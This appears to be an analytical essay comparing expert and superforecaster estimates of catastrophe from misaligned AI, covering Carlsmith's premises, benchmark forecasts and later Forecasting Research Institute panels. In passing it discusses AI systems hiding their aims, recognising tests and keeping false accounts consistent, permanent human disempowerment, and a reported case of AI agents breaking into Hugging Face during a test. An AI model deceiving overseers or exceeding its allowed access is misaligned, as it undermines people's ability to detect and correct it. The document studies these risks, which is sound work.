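Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage. This is about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters, so they nearly agree. They disagree strongly about whether such damage would lead to existential catastrophe, which has a 38% chance on Carlsmith's numbers and a 2% chance on the superforecasters'.

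This resembles the 2023 survey, in which the groups differed much less about grave harm than about extinction. It also suggests that disagreement about whether people would notice misalignment is not the main source of this gap, because damage on that scale would be an obvious warning even if people argued about its cause.

The superforecasters may have expected people to contain the systems once the damage was obvious. They may also have thought that an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without coming close to being able to take over the world. Either reason could have affected their forecasts on the fifth premise, so beliefs about the response could explain at most the eightfold difference at that stage. Confidence that people would correct small failures earlier could also explain some of the difference on the fourth premise.

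The last premise has little to do with detection. A forecaster could think that humans would permanently lose power and still expect the future to go well, as the skeptic who expected a benevolent AI takeover did. This premise accounts for a further factor of about 2.4 in the gap.

The superforecasters' answers aren't fully consistent. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall forecast. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters working alone gave a median of 13.5% for the fifth premise and 0.3% overall. By May 2023, after group discussion and with more forecasters taking part, the median for the fifth premise had fallen to 5%, but the overall median had risen to 1%.

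Carlsmith changed his view only somewhat, because he didn't find the written arguments very persuasive. The superforecasters also disagreed widely with one another. The original 21 gave probabilities from 0% to 70% that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power, so some of them thought that step was more likely than Carlsmith did.

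## Whether events since 2022 have moved either side

In 2023 the skeptics and the concerned group wrote down which events would change their forecasts, and by how much. Some of those events may have happened since, so in principle we can check whether people update as they said they would. The best way would be to ask the same people the same question again, either the tournament's on extinction or the 2023 study's on existential catastrophe, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat. We have only the results of some short-run forecasts, a few public statements by researchers, and newer surveys of mostly different people.

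### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Three of them concerned AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH consists of competition mathematics, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

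| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, while the experts' was 2030.

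An observer who began undecided about which group understood AI progress better should, after seeing any one of the four results, be between 68% and 79% confident that the experts did. If the four results were independent, together they would raise that confidence above 98%. They aren't independent, because much the same improvement in language models probably lies behind all of them, so a figure closer to the 68% to 79% range seems right.

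*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a separate set of benchmark forecasts. After a year of results, machine learning researchers made better forecasts, but superforecasters kept guessing too low. That is a little more worrying than a single bad guess, because they had a chance to learn from the first round.

Outside AI, the experts instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

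The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect technology in general to move fast, which would also explain why they did worse on climate. But the climate experts and the AI experts were largely different people, so the two results could be unrelated.

### Whether the accurate forecasters were more worried

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants with better short-run records tended to give higher or lower forecasts of extinction, since either pattern would have given us some reason to side with them. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

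This doesn't favour either side, but it also doesn't show that they are equally likely to be right. A person's skill at predicting the price of hydrogen by 2024 may have little to do with their judgement about AI in 2080. Overall accuracy also mixes AI with other subjects, so it could hide a relationship within the AI questions alone, and four AI results are too few to find one.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events over a short period. Its success gives only limited support to the skeptics, who tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, because predicting little change is much riskier over 78 years than over three.

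*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in 2026, cites the lack of a track record as a reason to keep these numbers out of policy altogether. It argues that no validated model or method produces them, so they may be guesses that look like measurements. The authors don't object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises the institute's expert panel. Their criticism applies especially to updating, because a forecaster without a model has to guess both the initial risk of extinction and how far an Olympiad gold should change that estimate.

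The next large set of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. An observer who started out undecided between the two groups would move to 90% in favour of the experts on this point if the answer were "yes", but only to 52% in favour of the superforecasters if it were "no", because both groups expected a "no".

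### What a surprise about abilities implies about detection

A superforecaster could be wrong by ten years in the Olympiad forecast and still be right that people would catch a misaligned AI in time. The benchmarks measure what a system can do when it tries. They don't test whether people would find hidden aims or whether a developer would switch a system off. A benchmark score is therefore not evidence about *s* (the chance that a sign appears), *r* (the chance that someone reads it correctly) or *a* (the chance that an adequate response follows) in the earlier formula.

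A mistake about the speed of progress could still lead to a mistake about the outcome, because faster progress leaves less time to fix misalignment. Suppose a skeptic expects ten years to pass between the first clear signs of misalignment and the first system that could do irreversible harm, and thinks developers will need six years to fix the problem. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the dangerous system arrives after five years and the fix comes a year too late. A skeptic who expected the fix to take two years could make the same mistake about progress and still be right that the fix would come in time.

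Greater capability could also affect detection directly, because a more capable system should be better at recognising a test or keeping a false account consistent. But the people looking for hidden aims can use more capable systems too, as the automated audits do, so detection could become either harder or easier overall.

The participants in the 2023 study had said in advance how they would react to news of this kind. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median would be 20% if it did and 23.75% if it didn't, so its members, if anything, saw such progress as slightly good news. The median skeptic's value of information was zero for this question and for questions about AI's skill at coding and forecasting.

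The forecasting question may already have been answered. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. The median skeptic had given the study's forecasting milestone a 19% chance, and the median concerned participant had given it 33%. If the July result is enough for a "yes", a skeptic who is unmoved by it is reacting as most of the skeptics said they would.

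But a consistent position can still be wrong. Someone who gave a low forecast because they expected superintelligent AI to arrive late, as James partly did, should raise that forecast when progress is faster than they expected. Only skeptics with other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or doubts that an AI would want to, can reasonably ignore such news.

### Waiting for the right people to change their minds

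Each group's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was about people it trusted: whether the tournament's median superforecaster would reach 5% on extinction, for the skeptics, and whether three of five alignment researchers would halve their estimates, for the concerned group. The five are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Rosenberg and colleagues give these medians:

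| By 2030 | Group | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe forecast if "yes" | Catastrophe forecast if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.67% |
| Three of five researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Three of five researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.39% |

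The skeptics gave a 5% chance that superforecasters would change their minds, and the concerned group gave a chance six times as high. A superforecaster whose current forecast is 0.38%, the tournament median, can consistently give at most a 7.6% chance of later forecasting 5%, so the skeptics' estimate was already close to the limit. That limit doesn't apply to the concerned group, whose members thought the superforecasters were wrong and might find out.

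Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters from that tournament, yet the median skeptic expected to rise only to 1% in a world where the median superforecaster had reached 5%. This is possible because all nine could be in the lower half of a group of 88, but it suggests they expected to stay well below their colleagues even if those colleagues changed their minds.

The concerned participants trust superforecasters more than the skeptics trust alignment researchers. A change of mind among superforecasters would matter to many of the concerned participants. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their views at all and two would become less worried. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they couldn't persuade Gus now, a later change of mind might not either, depending on their reasons.

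This may be partly because of how the participants framed the question. Good news from alignment researchers can only lower a forecast, and a skeptic already at 0.1% can't go much lower. A question about whether the researchers' estimates had doubled might have drawn a larger response, though Gus's reasoning seems to apply to that too.

### Riley and Claire

The question about alignment researchers was also the study's strongest divergent crux. The median pair for it was Riley, a concerned participant who put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic who put it at one in a billion.

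Riley gave a 20% chance that three of the five researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 33.8% if they didn't. Claire gave the event a 1% chance, and her forecast would stay at one in a billion either way, so the gap between them is practically equal to Riley's forecast.

Riley's odds are 0.25 to 1 and Claire's are about 0.0101 to 1. The geometric mean is about 0.050 to 1, a compromise probability of 4.8%. The expected gap is then

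0.048 × 15 + 0.952 × 33.75 ≈ 32.9 percentage points,

which is about 2.9 points wider than the present 30. On the study's logarithmic measure the disagreement grows by 10.33%, and Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 30 points to get 33.1.

As with the question about regulation, the expected gap widens because of the compromise probability. With Riley's own 20% instead, it stays at 30 points. A "yes" would halve the gap, far more than the study's best convergent crux could narrow the gap between Blake and Yael.

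Soares, one of the five researchers, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on insider.gr calls the book the most extreme expression of the warning about AI, so it would be surprising if Soares's estimate had halved. If it hasn't, a "yes" would need three of the other four estimates to have halved.

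In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable". Harford (2026) quotes both in *The problem with P(doom)*, along with Hinton's remark that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Neither researcher is on the study's list, and a single estimate from each doesn't show whether their views have changed.

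### What experts and superforecasters said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a question similar to one in the tournament.

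The results appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and in the institute's later post on automated forecasts. These are the experts' medians:

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for 2100, but they were a different group of experts, so the median could have fallen without anyone becoming less worried. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, and a broader panel would probably have given a lower figure in 2022 as well.

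In those two posts, the institute gives the median catastrophe forecast for experts but not for superforecasters, so the posts don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' forecast for 2100 is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. It may be a coincidence, but the first figure is close to the superforecasters' 2022 forecast for catastrophe, and the second is near the AI experts' forecast from that year. Disagreement about the speed of progress could by itself produce a gap of about that size.

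I doubt that events since 2022 have moved either side, because the groups' extinction forecasts still differed by a factor of about six when the tournament's participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Still, the panel's answers suggest that many experts who are surprised by AI's abilities should also revise their estimates of its risk. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. That is almost the same as disagreeing about whether misalignment would be caught in time, but the institute doesn't report a probability for it.

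Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For superforecasters, that implies about an 18% chance of such an event by 2031. Skeptics had given only a 3% chance of a large AI disaster by 2030, but most of the difference could come from the lower threshold for deaths, because that disaster had to kill more than 10,000 people or cost over $10 billion.

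Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

Superforecasters in 2026 therefore expected visible harm from AI and thought government intervention quite possible. That fits a belief that people will get warnings and respond to them. But these forecasts are weak evidence about misalignment in particular, because the forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and faults in critical infrastructure, and an AI system can cause a blackout even if it has only the goals its developers intended.

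### Figures that look like changes in risk

The institute has also asked the panel about timelines. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, if AGI arrives before 2100. More precisely, the panel forecast when more than half its members will agree that AGI exists. The wording matters, and the institute has already revised its account of an earlier question about other people's judgements after readers objected. Commenters discuss that correction beneath Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

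A forecaster's new date for AGI can't be converted into a new risk estimate without further assumptions. If a superforecaster moved AGI from 2060 to 2050 and thought every later year equally dangerous, the period of risk before 2100 would grow from 40 years to 50. A forecast of 0.38% would rise to about 0.48%, still well below the experts' 3%. The increase could be much larger for someone who thinks people would have learned to control AI during the lost decade.

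Other surveys use similar terms for different outcomes. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, reports a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. It counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, whereas a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of "extinction or extreme disempowerment", which includes outcomes where people are disempowered but survive.

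The panel also gave all its answers before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Forecasts made since then come from AI models. In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models about the same kind of catastrophe, and their median forecast was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the experts' figures. The summer's incidents may have raised the models' forecasts, or the models may give higher forecasts than the panel regardless. Asking the same models the same questions with only the news up to May would help to distinguish these explanations.

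The closest thing to a later measure of people's forecasts is a poll of AI researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a policy preference, which people can hold without forecasting a high risk. Gus, who never put the risk above 1%, told the other participants in 2023 that 1% was already high.
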